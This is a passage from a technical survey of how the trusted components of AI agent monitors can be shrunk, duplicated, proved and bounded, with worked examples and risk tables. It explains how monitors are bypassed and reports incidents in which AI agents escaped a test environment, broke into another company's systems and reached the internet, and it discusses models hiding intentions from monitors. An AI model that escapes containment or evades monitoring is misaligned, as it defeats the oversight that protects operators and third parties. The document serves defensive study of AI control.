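To tolerate *f* faulty domains, PIEQ requires *f* + 1 disjoint proofs. If the conclusion were false, each proof would contain a false observation from a different domain, so *f* + 1 domains would be faulty, which contradicts the assumption that at most *f* are. The rule resembles requiring every monitor to approve. With three domains and three required proofs, two faulty domains can't cause a wrongful promotion, but losing one domain is enough to block a correct promotion.

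As a second check, PIEQ keeps a list of possible explanations and removes one only when *f* + 1 disjoint proofs refute it. It allows a change only if the change is safe under every explanation that remains. Otherwise it requests another measurement or refers the case to a human. In the database example, PIEQ blocks promotion at first, queries the other two domains, and allows promotion once all three show that the primary is down.

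He and Yu tested PIEQ on 36 incidents they had written, 31 of which respected its assumptions. With scripted agents, the first version allowed one unsafe change because it combined observations from before and after the system had changed. The repaired version allowed none and completed all nine changes that were both safe and needed. A majority vote of five agents with the same data allowed six unsafe changes, as many as a single agent with no such checks.

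They then ran each incident five times in each of three arrangements, using live language models. PIEQ allowed no unsafe change in the 465 runs that respected the assumptions, whether one agent or five submitted proofs. These runs repeat only 31 incidents, so they are much weaker evidence than 465 different incidents would be. In another 75 runs, the researchers deliberately broke an assumption, for example by assigning a sensor to the wrong domain, and PIEQ allowed 47 unsafe changes.

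A separate test shows how a fault can stay hidden. One incident included an incorrect rule, but a live model never used it to complete an unsafe proposal in 20 runs. When the researchers added a program that automatically drew every conclusion the rules allowed, the unsafe change went through in all 20. The model's failure to use the rule this way had protected the system, although no theorem relied on that failure.

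PIEQ therefore still trusts the collectors, the map of failure domains, the operator's rules and list of explanations, the components that enforce its permits, and the one program that checks and counts the proofs. He and Yu include wrong domain labels and shared causes in their risk bound. Their test on a real database cluster had a possible shared cause, because all six containers ran on one operating-system kernel.

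### A supercomputer runtime with several coordinators

PIEQ divides the evidence but has one program judge it, whereas *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) divides the decision. The paper describes a product from Metere's company, Enclawed, for agents that start simulations on supercomputers. One simulation may run as thousands of cooperating processes, and most existing controls check the agent's request only before the job starts.

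In this runtime, each process has a supervisor program that lets it run only while it holds a lease, a permission that expires after a few seconds. To renew the lease, the supervisor regularly sends a message signed by a hardware device, which also reports whether anyone has tampered with it. Several coordinators check the messages and record new leases in a shared ledger. The supervisor pauses the process if the lease expires and kills it if the device reports tampering.

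With *n* coordinators, a ledger entry needs *q* = *n* − ⌊(*n* − 1)/3⌋ signatures. Any two quorums share at least 2*q* − *n* coordinators, so the ledger can't split into conflicting versions if fewer than 2*q* − *n* coordinators are faulty.

| Coordinators | Signatures needed | Faulty coordinators that still cannot split the ledger | Coordinators that can be down without stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
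| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The runtime also has to identify dishonest coordinators. In the standard protocol that Metere started from, a coordinator can support one entry in an early round of voting and a conflicting one in a later round. It never signs two statements for the same round, so its signatures alone don't prove misconduct. Metere adds a final signature that identifies the entry but not the round, so two conflicting final signatures from one coordinator are enough proof to expel it. An exhaustive computer check of a small model with four coordinators, two of them faulty, found no split that left the culprits unidentified.

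Metere ran 12 scenarios on a simulation with 16 processes and four coordinators, a number that tolerates one fault. All ended as the design intended:

- When one coordinator crashed, the other three carried on and no process paused.
- When two were shut down, all 16 processes paused 3.2 seconds later. They resumed 1.3 seconds after the coordinators restarted.
- When two coordinators signed conflicting final statements with their genuine keys, the ledger did not split, and the system expelled both.
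- When two colluding coordinators refused to support the others' entries, the ledger stopped and every process paused. The system could not expel them, because withholding a vote leaves no proof.

The last two attacks exceed the protocol's limit. The third outcome is less reassuring than the first because the ledger could in principle have split.

The coordinators agree on which processes may run but don't check what those processes compute. In a test with 16 agents, every agent kept a valid lease throughout, but only five reported a result within 1% of the result in their own simulation's log. The runtime also relies on the hardware devices, on administrators' keys that can approve new members and policies, and on a supervisor that the job's own user account can stop. Metere ran everything on one computer with at most one real device, so the tests show how the protocol handles faulty coordinators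 but not whether separate machines would fail independently.

### Who counts the votes

A program that collects the monitors' votes and tells the bank to pay is a single point of failure, like the combiner discussed earlier. The system that carries out the action can remove this weakness by checking the approvals itself. Each supervisor in Metere's runtime does this by verifying the coordinators' individual signatures.

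A threshold signature achieves the same with one signature. Three monitors each hold a share of a private key, and signing requires any two of them. In a simplified example, the secret is 7 and the shares are points on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The monitors receive its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret (the first two give 2 × 10 − 13 = 7), but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. Real schemes use modular arithmetic, and the monitors combine partial signatures without having to reassemble the key.

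For a payment, the procedure is as follows:

1. The agent sends each monitor the complete request, with the recipient, the amount and a number that can be used only once.
2. Each monitor that approves computes a partial signature on that exact request.
3. Any program, even the agent's own, combines two partial signatures into one.
4. The bank checks the result against a single public key, confirms that the number is unused, and pays.

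The program in step 3 can lose or withhold signatures, but it can't forge an approval. The bank also refuses the script from the earlier payments example, because the script has no valid signature.

Metere decided against threshold signatures because the combined signature does not reveal who signed, and the runtime needs that information to expel a dishonest coordinator. Individual signatures identify the signers, but every target then needs an up-to-date list of monitors. A threshold signature suits a target that can store only one key, and the monitors can log their partial signatures separately for an investigator.

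Both methods require cooperation from the target. Many outside services accept only a password or an access key, so a program on the operator's side has to hold that credential and check the signatures, and that program remains a single point of failure. PIEQ has a similar limitation in its database tests. A purpose-built adapter checks each permit inside the database transaction that makes the change, but the ordinary interface for promoting a replica does not check permits.

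### Dependencies that remain

Even with no central counter, one fault may still affect enough monitors to form a quorum.

| Shared dependency | How one fault reaches several monitors | What an operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Every copy has the same bug or receives the same faulty update | Use different programs and update them at different times |
| Keys | One service stores all the shares, or one machine created the whole key and kept a copy | Store the shares separately and generate them without ever creating the whole key |
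| Administrators | One person, or one stolen password, can change every monitor | Give each monitor a different administrator |
| Cloud provider | An outage or a compromised account affects all the machines | Use different providers and accounts |
| Inputs and policy | Every monitor reads the same false record or applies the same wrong rule | Use separate sources and have someone else review the rules |

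The operator can check each row by counting. If three monitors run on two cloud providers, one provider hosts at least two of them, which is enough to approve a payment. The operator therefore needs three providers to tolerate the compromise of one. Likewise, if one person administers two of the three monitors, anyone who steals that person's password can approve a payment.

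## Smaller and formally verified trusted components

Running several monitors doesn't help against a bug they all share or a wrong rule they all apply. An engineer can also make the trusted part more trustworthy by shrinking it and then proving that it meets its specification. In 1972, Anderson asked for a reference monitor small enough to analyze completely. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, have since made this kind of analysis possible for some real software.

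### Trusting a small checker instead of a large producer

A puzzle can be hard to solve even when a solution is easy to check. In 1996, Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this difference to let an operating-system kernel run programs from sources it had no reason to trust. They called the method proof-carrying code:

1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read.
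2. The kernel derives a logical statement from the program's machine code. The statement is true only if the program obeys the policy.
3. The program's author supplies a proof of that statement along with the code.
4. A small checker verifies the proof, and the kernel then runs the program without further checks.

Nobody has to trust the author or the tools used to find the proof. If someone alters the code in transit, the proof will normally no longer fit and the checker will reject the code. If the proof still fits, the altered code also obeys the policy. Necula argued in 1997 that a signature from a trusted programmer is weaker evidence, because trusted people, and the compilers they write, can make errors or even act maliciously. The remaining trusted parts are the policy, the step that derives the statement, and the checker.

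A proof of this kind covers every run of a program. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, so recent systems require evidence about one action at a time. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the agent submits each tool call with a proof that the call satisfies an agreed contract. A gate makes the call only if the proof is correct, and otherwise returns the reason for the refusal to the agent. The operator still has to trust the proof checker, the gate's software and the tools' descriptions of the world. If the description of a payment tool leaves out a fee, the agent can correctly prove that a payment stays within budget and still overspend.

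*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) also builds on Necula's idea, but the agent supplies only an action in a strict format. A general-purpose logic solver checks the action against the current state and the safety rules. The agent does not have to write a proof, but the operator has to trust the solver, which is usually a far larger program than a proof checker.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) removes the need to trust solvers by having verified checkers examine the certificates the solvers produce. AI agents wrote the checkers and the proofs that the checkers are correct. The design assumes that any of these agents may cheat, for example by weakening a specification until it is trivial or by inserting a command that skips a proof. The list of what must still be trusted is fairly long and includes the proof assistant's kernel, several compilers, the programs that read the input and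 print the verdict, and the people who review the specifications.

### What the seL4 proof covers and what it cost

The best-known verified component is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the code always follows an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour. They proved that the code does only what a detailed design allows, and that the design allows only what the specification allows. Many theorems about the specification therefore also hold for the code. They later used this result to prove that a suitably configured kernel stops programs from altering each other's data.

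The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. Much of the effort went into methods and tools that later projects could reuse, and the developers estimated that a second such proof would take about six person-years. The work uncovered more than 140 bugs that earlier testing and use had missed.

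seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take as given. The hardware must behave as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody may have tampered with it. The proof also assumes that the boot code, the handwritten assembly code and the management of the processor's caches are correct. The developers review these parts by hand and accept that they may still contain faults. The 2009 proof assumed a correct compiler as well. On some types of processor, an automatic tool now verifies the compiled code, so users of seL4 no longer have to trust the compiler or linker there.

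A kernel like this could keep an agent's program out of the monitor's memory, which would be an improvement on the large host systems that most agent monitors trust. But the kernel's proof would not cover the monitor itself, or effects that reach the outside world by another route. The monitor needs its own proof, and three works from 2026 offer such proofs.

### Lean-checked rules and 18 unsafe actions

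*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to attach proofs to an agent's actions. For each type of action, somebody writes one condition that must hold before the action and another that must hold after it. Before a deletion, for example, the file may have to be inside the sandbox, belong to the user and be more than 30 days old.

A certificate has to pass two checks. Lean's kernel must accept the proof, and an audit must show that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and any further assumptions the certificate declares. The audit is necessary because Lean's "sorry" command lets a user assert any statement without proving it, and so forge a certificate for anything.

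Some of the declared assumptions are standard theorems that Lean's library does not yet contain in a suitable form, and others are cryptographic, such as the strength of a hash function. Further formal work could remove both kinds. Other assumptions concern the judgement of a model or a person, such as the assumption that a classifier correctly decides whether a document supports a claim. Koomullil expects these to remain, because removing them would require a formal theory of whether natural language is correct.

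The proof for agent actions depends on no axioms, which makes it one of the strongest in the collection. Koomullil tested the corresponding gate on an agent that managed files in a sandbox. Koomullil originally planned to inject malicious instructions, but the agent's model, GPT-5, ignored more than 95% of them in a preliminary check. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 known-unsafe actions directly into the agent's sequence of proposed actions. The gate blocked 12 of them (67%), while a list of forbidden patterns blocked five. The gate also let through all six legitimate actions that deleted or changed files. Koomullil reports that it missed the 95% target set in advance.

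Five of the six unsafe actions that got through were deletions under a rule that permitted up to five. The gate blocked the sixth deletion in the series. The other action moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moves had no condition about age. The gate therefore applied the rules correctly and the proof holds, but a third of the unsafe actions went through because no rule prohibited them. The 67% block rate is a poor guide to other systems because it depends on how many of the 18 hand-picked actions fell outside the rules. The cause of the failures is more informative, and Koomullil points out that the log can be used to find the rules that need extending.

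The conditions also refer to a model of the file system. If the program that fills in the model records the wrong owner for a file, Lean will correctly check a condition about the wrong owner.

### A model compared with a runtime on 70,000 inputs

In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) proves properties of Mashin, a system for running AI workflows. The proofs contain 454 theorems in about 12,000 lines for the proof assistant Rocq, though McCann counts only 30 as core results. In the model, a program can act only by issuing directives of 14 kinds, such as a web request or a call to a language model. The system runs four checks before carrying out each directive and three further steps afterwards, including recording the directive. If a check fails, the program stops making progress and has no effect.

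Under the main theorem, every program run this way is safe. Safety is defined by a flag that starts off and is turned on by a check, and a program may affect the outside world only while the flag is on. But the check turns the flag on even when it refuses permission, and the flag then stays on. A program that ran one check, received a refusal and acted anyway would therefore count as safe. Mashin's model does not behave like this, and McCann proves separately that a refused directive has no effect, but the main theorem alone guarantees less than its name suggests. A proof assistant cannot detect this kind of weakness, so people have to read the definitions.

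McCann then checked working software against the model, using a 148-line reference program copied closely from the Rocq specification. The program made the same permission decisions as the specification, and McCann compared its decisions with the runtime's on random sequences of directives. The program and the runtime disagreed on the 188th input, where the specification allowed a command that the runtime refused. This happened because two parts of the runtime used different names for the same permission, although each part worked correctly by itself. After McCann fixed this, tests of seven properties on 10,000 inputs each produced no disagreements.

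This is good evidence that the two agree on ordinary inputs, and the early discovery shows that the method can find real bugs. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker can search for rare inputs that random testing is likely to miss. A fault that appears on one random input in a million has a 99% chance of escaping 10,000 trials. It is also unclear what McCann tested. The main account describes a comparison with the deployed runtime, but the limitations section describes a comparison with a reference interpreter and says that the runtime was not tested directly.

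McCann's claim to meet the same standard of evidence as seL4 is too strong, because seL4's developers proved their C code correct. Mashin narrows the gap by automatically generating its decision-making component from the Rocq code, but the operator still has to trust the translation, the surrounding runtime and the operating system. The proofs also assume complete mediation, which here means that every effect takes the form of a directive.

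### A monitor proved sound on paper

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, study agents that attack a client's computers, with permission, to find weaknesses. A contract might limit the agent to subdomains of example.com, two read-only types of web request, and at most 10,000 requests, and let it send its findings only to the operator's dashboard. The monitor allows an event if its target is in scope, its type is allowed and not forbidden, it fits the remaining budget, and any data it declares goes to an approved destination. The budget check has the same form as Ray's payment cap.

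The main theorem states that, for every finite sequence of proposed events, the events the monitor lets through satisfy the contract. The proof, which Lean has checked, makes no assumptions about the agent. Like Ray's proof for the cap, it adds one event at a time.

David and colleagues list three trusted parts: the monitor's implementation, the points where it intercepts effects, and the contract. They present a formal model but no working monitor, so the monitor's code still has to be written and checked. The operator also has to meet the earlier conditions about complete, correct and timely records, and make sure each event declares every disclosure the contract is meant to control.

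These duties are harder than they look. A subdomain of example.com may point to another company's server, and its address may change after the check. The interception point must be where web requests are readable, so a kernel hook is not enough. The event also omits message content, so a permitted request could carry stolen data to a permitted server.

Verifying each new tool before the agent uses it could spare an operator some of this work, but David and colleagues show that no program can always determine in advance whether a tool will ever attempt a forbidden action. If such a program existed, we could give it a tool that simulates any chosen computation and attempts the forbidden action only if the computation finishes. We could then use the program to decide whether any computation finishes, which Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do in every case. Cautious analysis can still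 approve some tools, but it will also reject some harmless ones.

### Proving the code that runs

Engineers can narrow the gap between the formal model and the code by writing the monitor in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime written in Lean, so its theorems are about the code that runs. In *Tether* (2026), a policy engine verified in Lean compiles directly into the running monitor. Engineers then have no separate model to compare with the code, but they still rely on Lean's compiler and the machine that runs the monitor.

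*Tether* also deals with the problem that, when it intercepts an agent's terminal command, the text may not reveal which files the command will change or what it will send. Running the command to find out could cause the very harm the monitor is meant to prevent. A verified policy engine correctly judges the effects reported to it, but its verdict can still be wrong if another component works out those effects incorrectly.

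### Cryptographic proofs that an action met a policy

The methods described so far require the system that receives an action to check a proof or apply the policy itself. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof that its action satisfies a policy. The receiver could check this proof without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all of the agent's data.

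The method turns the policy into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a payment must go to account 3 or account 8, and its amount *v* must match an invoice for *i*. For recipient *r*, the policy becomes

(*r* − 3)² × (*r* − 8)² + (*v* − *i*)² = 0.

A $500 payment to account 8 against a $500 invoice gives 0, so it satisfies the policy. The same payment to account 5 gives 4 × 9 = 36 and fails. No term can be negative, so a failure in one part cannot cancel a failure in another.

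The agent then produces a proof that it knows some private data *w* for which

*R*(public data, *w*) = 0,

where *R* is the arithmetic version of the policy. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an agent without such data has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. Attestation shows which code a machine loaded, whereas this proof concerns the action itself and doesn't depend on a hardware maker's key.

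The private data may still be false. If the invoice is part of *w*, the agent can invent one for $500 and produce a valid proof. Under a daily cap, it could claim to have spent nothing today. An operator can prevent this by having the bank sign the running total and requiring a valid signature in the policy, which means trusting the bank's records instead of the agent's. Gabbay states that the certificate also doesn't show that the policy is wise, that the compiler from logic to arithmetic is free of bugs, or that the proof system's parameters are properly chosen. The proposal includes no working agent system and no measurements of how long the proofs take to produce.

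### Thompson's compiler and how far the regress goes

A proof about source code leaves open whether the compiled program matches that code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed how an attacker could exploit this gap. The attacker changes a compiler so that any login program it compiles accepts a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code could find this change, so the attacker adds a second one that inserts both changes whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself. The attacker compiles this altered source code once, installs the resulting compiler and restores the original source code. The source code of both programs is now clean, but every new version of the compiler built with the installed one still contains the attack.

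The same attack could make a payment monitor with verified source code exempt one account, or make a proof checker accept a false proof. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and he noted that the attack could also be placed at a lower level, even in a processor's microcode.

David A. Wheeler's answer, which he published in 2005 and later developed in his doctoral thesis, is diverse double-compiling. Suppose we suspect a compiler *S* that was built by compiling its own source code with itself. We take an unrelated compiler *T* and do the following:

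1. Compile the source code of *S* with *T*. The result, *X*, should behave like an honest *S*, although its machine code differs because *T* translates differently.
2. Compile the same source code with *X* to obtain *Y*.
3. Compare *Y* with *S*, bit by bit.

If *S* contains no hidden attack, *S* and *X* translate any program identically, so *Y* and *S* match exactly. If *S* contains a hidden attack that *T* does not share, *Y* and *S* differ. *T* does not have to be trustworthy in other respects. The method requires deterministic compilation, and a match does not show that the source code itself is harmless. Wheeler applied the method successfully to real compilers, including a version of GCC.

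Reproducible builds help detect tampering during compilation. Developers remove timestamps and other sources of variation so that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same program. Several people can then compile a monitor independently and compare the results, which exposes tampering on a single build server. An outsider can also compute the measurement that an attestation should contain. However, if everyone uses the same compiler infected by Thompson's attack, they will all get the same infected program, so detecting that attack also requires diverse double-compiling or compilers with separate origins.

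seL4's developers can instead check the compiled kernel against its verified source code, so a compiler that inserted an attack would fail the check. The tools that do the checking are themselves compiled programs, but an attacker would have to deceive them as well as the compiler. Proofs have a similar advantage, because an auditor can recheck the same proof with a separately written checker. None of these methods removes the hardware from the trusted computing base, and none can determine whether the policy is right.

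For most agent monitors, the compiler is probably not the weakest component. The unsafe actions in Koomullil's test got through because rules were missing, and the script in the earlier payments example needed only a route to the bank that had no hook. An operator should usually close gaps like these before paying for a verified compiler.

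## How to state and bound the trust that remains

Proofs, signatures and duplicate monitors cannot eliminate the trusted computing base, even in combination. Somebody still has to trust a clock, a bank's records or a chip maker. But an operator can list what must still be trusted, work out how each item could fail, and estimate the risk where there is evidence.

### Drawing the residual trust boundary

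The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the guarantee as one sentence about the world, not about the log. For the payments assistant, this could be "the assistant never pays any recipient more than $1,000 in one calendar day".
2. Start from the effect, here money leaving the account, and work backwards through enforcement, decision, aggregation, transport and capture. Include whatever feeds each component, such as its clock, settings and keys.
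3. Suppose each item fails while everything else works. If the sentence could then be false, the item belongs inside the boundary.
4. Apply the protections one at a time. Cross out the assumptions that each protection makes unnecessary, and add the new ones it needs.
5. Stop when no affordable protection would replace an assumption with a more believable one. The items still on the list form the residual trust boundary.

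Operators can easily do only half of step 4. For example, an operator who adds attestation may cross the developer off the list but forget to add the hardware maker, which leaves the list incomplete.

Suppose the payments assistant has three protections. Only the gateway holds the bank login. A separate program compares the gateway's log with the bank's statement every night. The bank also refuses to let more than $5,000 a day leave the account, and only the account's owner can change that limit. For the $1,000 cap, the list might look like this:

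| What the cap assumes | What could make it false | What would reveal this | How long that takes | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every transfer goes through the gateway | A copy of the bank login in a script or test account | A payment on the statement that the log lacks | Up to a day | The bank's $5,000 limit |
| Each record matches the instruction the bank receives | An adapter that misreads a currency | Different amounts in the log and the statement | Up to a day | The bank's $5,000 limit |
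| The clock is right | A faulty time server, or someone who can set the clock | Comparison with a second clock | About a minute | The cap for each day as the clock counted it |
| The gateway handles one payment at a time and keeps its counter after a crash | A software bug, or a restart from an old backup | A new total computed from the log | Up to a day | A complete log and the bank's limit |
| Nobody has changed the cap or the length of a day | An administrator, or a thief with an administrator's password | A message to a second person about every change | Until that person reads it | Whatever cap is now set, and the bank's limit |
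| The gateway runs the reviewed code | A bad update or a compromised build server | An attestation with the wrong measurement | Until the next check | The bank's limit, and log entries already copied elsewhere |
| The bank carries out each instruction once | A fault at the bank | The statement, or a complaint from the recipient | A day to several weeks | A log of what the gateway requested |

Five rows list the bank's limit in the last column, so it matters whether one stolen password can change both the cap and that limit. If it can, all five fallbacks can be lost at once. "Up to a day" also holds only if the nightly comparison runs, so a missed comparison should raise its own alarm.

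Every other guarantee needs its own table. The email policy assumes that future violations will resemble the calibration sample. This can gradually stop being true without any component failing, and only a review of emails that the monitor let through would reveal the change. Under a third policy, Ray's assistant sends nothing after the user revokes its access. This assumes that the revocation message reaches the monitor, but losing that message would cause no visible error. A safer design gives the assistant a permission that expires every few minutes unless the user's account renews it.

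Each row should also have a date, because its evidence becomes outdated. Researchers have given this little attention. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and found 105 mainly about behaviour, but only 14 about whether the results stay valid over time. Without better advice, an operator should at least recheck the table after any change to the model, tools or gateway.

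### How long detection takes in practice

OpenAI has made some real detection times public. In July 2026, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then set a target of alerting its staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show that it is false within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. A separate control can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

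Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two results. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before their break-in at Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

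The September result is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July and already knew what the replay contained. Neither result shows how many breaches the system misses. The 30-minute target doesn't show this either. Its time starts only when a concern surfaces, so a breach that nobody notices never counts as late. An operator who fills in the "how long" column should give the time from the failure itself, and write "unknown" if nothing would reveal the failure.

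### What tests can show about *q*

In the bound δ + *q*, *q* is the probability that at least one assumption in the table fails. A clean test result puts an upper limit on such a probability only if the tests are a random sample of future use.

The Unfireable Safety Kernel, the separate control process that Dobrin and Chmiel built, recorded no bypass in 6,240 authorization attempts. Suppose these attempts were independent random samples of the requests it will receive in future. If the true bypass rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no bypass in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

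(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For *n* = 6,240, the limit is about 0.0005, or one bypass in 2,000 attempts. Even a rate that low would give little protection against repeated attempts, since somebody who made 1,000 would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

However, Dobrin and Chmiel chose the attempts from types of attack they had thought of, such as forged approvals and reused tokens, rather than sampling at random. An adaptive adversary can read the kernel's public code, look for a type of attack they missed, and use only that one. If such an attack exists, it may work every time, and testing thousands more forged approvals would not reveal it.

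Repetition also makes the count look more impressive than it is. For one part of the campaign, Dobrin and Chmiel sort the attacks into eight classes. If all the attacks in a class succeed or fail together, there are only eight independent observations, and the upper limit is 31%. Even that limit holds only if the eight classes are a random sample of all possible classes.

Dobrin and Chmiel fairly describe their result as evidence about the attacks they tried and "not a completeness proof". They also say they assumed, without testing it, that the adversary can't read the operator's signing key or change the environment of the program that manages the policy. A real attacker might well start with the key or that environment, and the 6,240 attempts provide no evidence about attacks on either.

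Sampled checks can miss ordinary faults too. Dobrin and Chmiel rewrote their kernel in another programming language and compared the two versions on a sample of requests before each change. They later began replaying the full set of requests against the live system every day, and the first run found nine differences the sampled check had missed.

Some tests support stronger conclusions. The function that decides whether to contact the kernel after a failure has only twelve possible input combinations. Dobrin and Chmiel tested all twelve, which proves the properties they checked, but only for that function.

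Randomly sampling real use gives a valid estimate of how often monitoring accidentally misses violations. OpenAI's monitoring begins with inexpensive classifiers, and a random 5% of the activity they pass still gets a more careful review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If an operator reviews 10,000 such samples and finds no violation, the violation rate in the passed activity is below about 0.0003 at 95% confidence, assuming the reviewer recognises every violation. If the reviewer recognises only half, the limit is 0.0006. The sample can't include an action that no hook recorded, and an attacker who needs only one action has a 95% chance of avoiding the review.

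For gaps that an attacker could use, the operator can measure how good the search for them is. Suppose the operator hides some gaps in a copy of the system, and a team of testers finds 90% of them. The operator had thought there was a 20% chance that the real system contained a gap, and the same team finds none there. The chance that a gap exists is now

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If the team finds only half of the hidden gaps, the result is 11%. The 20% is a guess, and hidden gaps are probably easier to find than real ones, so 2.4% is likely optimistic. But the operator has to state both numbers to do the calculation, so other people can dispute them.

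The testers should also be able to adapt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This resembles a real attack much more closely than a fixed list does, but it still can't rule out gaps, particularly ones that a later model could find.

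### Assurance cases and defeaters

Some rows of the table will never have a believable number. Engineers in other fields handle such claims with assurance cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the best-known type, the safety case, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence, such as a proof, a test or an inspection.

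For the payments assistant, the main claim is that real payments stay within the cap. It follows from two smaller claims, that the recorded payments stay within the cap and that the record matches reality. Ray's proof is the evidence for the first. The second divides into one claim for each row of the table, so the claim that the monitor is intact becomes a branch of the argument with its own evidence. In most systems this branch will be much larger than the proof.

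A defeater is a reason that would undo a claim. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute adapted the term from philosophy for assurance cases and distinguished three kinds. Suppose the claim is that only the gateway holds the bank login, and the evidence is a scan of the company's computers that found no other copy.

- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim. For example, a developer emailed the login to a contractor.
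- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. For example, the scan skipped the backup server.
- An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. For example, the scan looked for the password, but the bank also accepts access tokens.

The team writes down each defeater, then either shows that it doesn't apply or leaves it in the case as a remaining doubt. The "what could make it false" column is a good place to start, though it lists mostly rebutting defeaters. Undercutting defeaters are harder to find, because every test result is true and the scan worked as its author intended.

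AI companies have begun to use this approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

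Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should keep agent transcripts in write-once storage, attack their own sandboxes, and prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The automatic pause is useful because many monitoring systems assume that somebody reads the alerts, and this rule stops the run when nobody does. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

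In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, and it brought in outside assessors to complement them. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine four claims quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

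The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detectability. If monitors couldn't detect subversion, they would report none whether or not it had occurred. This possibility is an undercutting defeater. OpenAI itself notes that a model is harder to monitor when it leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning. An assessor should therefore settle the claim about detectability before giving any weight to a clean record of internal use. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they lack the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Limited access matters because outsiders are more likely than the authors to look for defeaters.

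### How aviation treats a trusted monitor

Aircraft engineers also have to combine a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler, verifiable one. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose. The complex controller normally operates the machine while a simple, verified controller is on standby. A trusted decision module measures the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it.

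Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres. It climbs at up to 5 metres per second, the decision module checks its height every half-second, and the simple controller needs 10 metres to stop a climb. The drone can rise 2.5 metres between checks, so the module has to switch at

120 − 10 − 2.5 = 107.5 metres.

The drone then stays below the limit whatever the complex controller does, provided that the altimeter reading and the figures for climbing and stopping are correct. These conditions are the design's trust assumptions.

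The standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for drones and broadened in 2021 to other aircraft, develops this approach under the name run-time assurance. It surrounds the untrusted "complex function" with an input manager that checks the sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The developer doesn't have to produce the usual evidence for the complex function, but the surrounding parts need evidence in proportion to the possible harm.

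DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. Regulators of large passenger aircraft also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and that catastrophic failures be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, so engineers rely mainly on design and analysis.

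The monitor must also be independent of the function it watches. Running it on a separate processor does not help if the monitor and the function both depend on the same altimeter and it reads 20 metres too low. The input manager exists partly to catch such shared faults.

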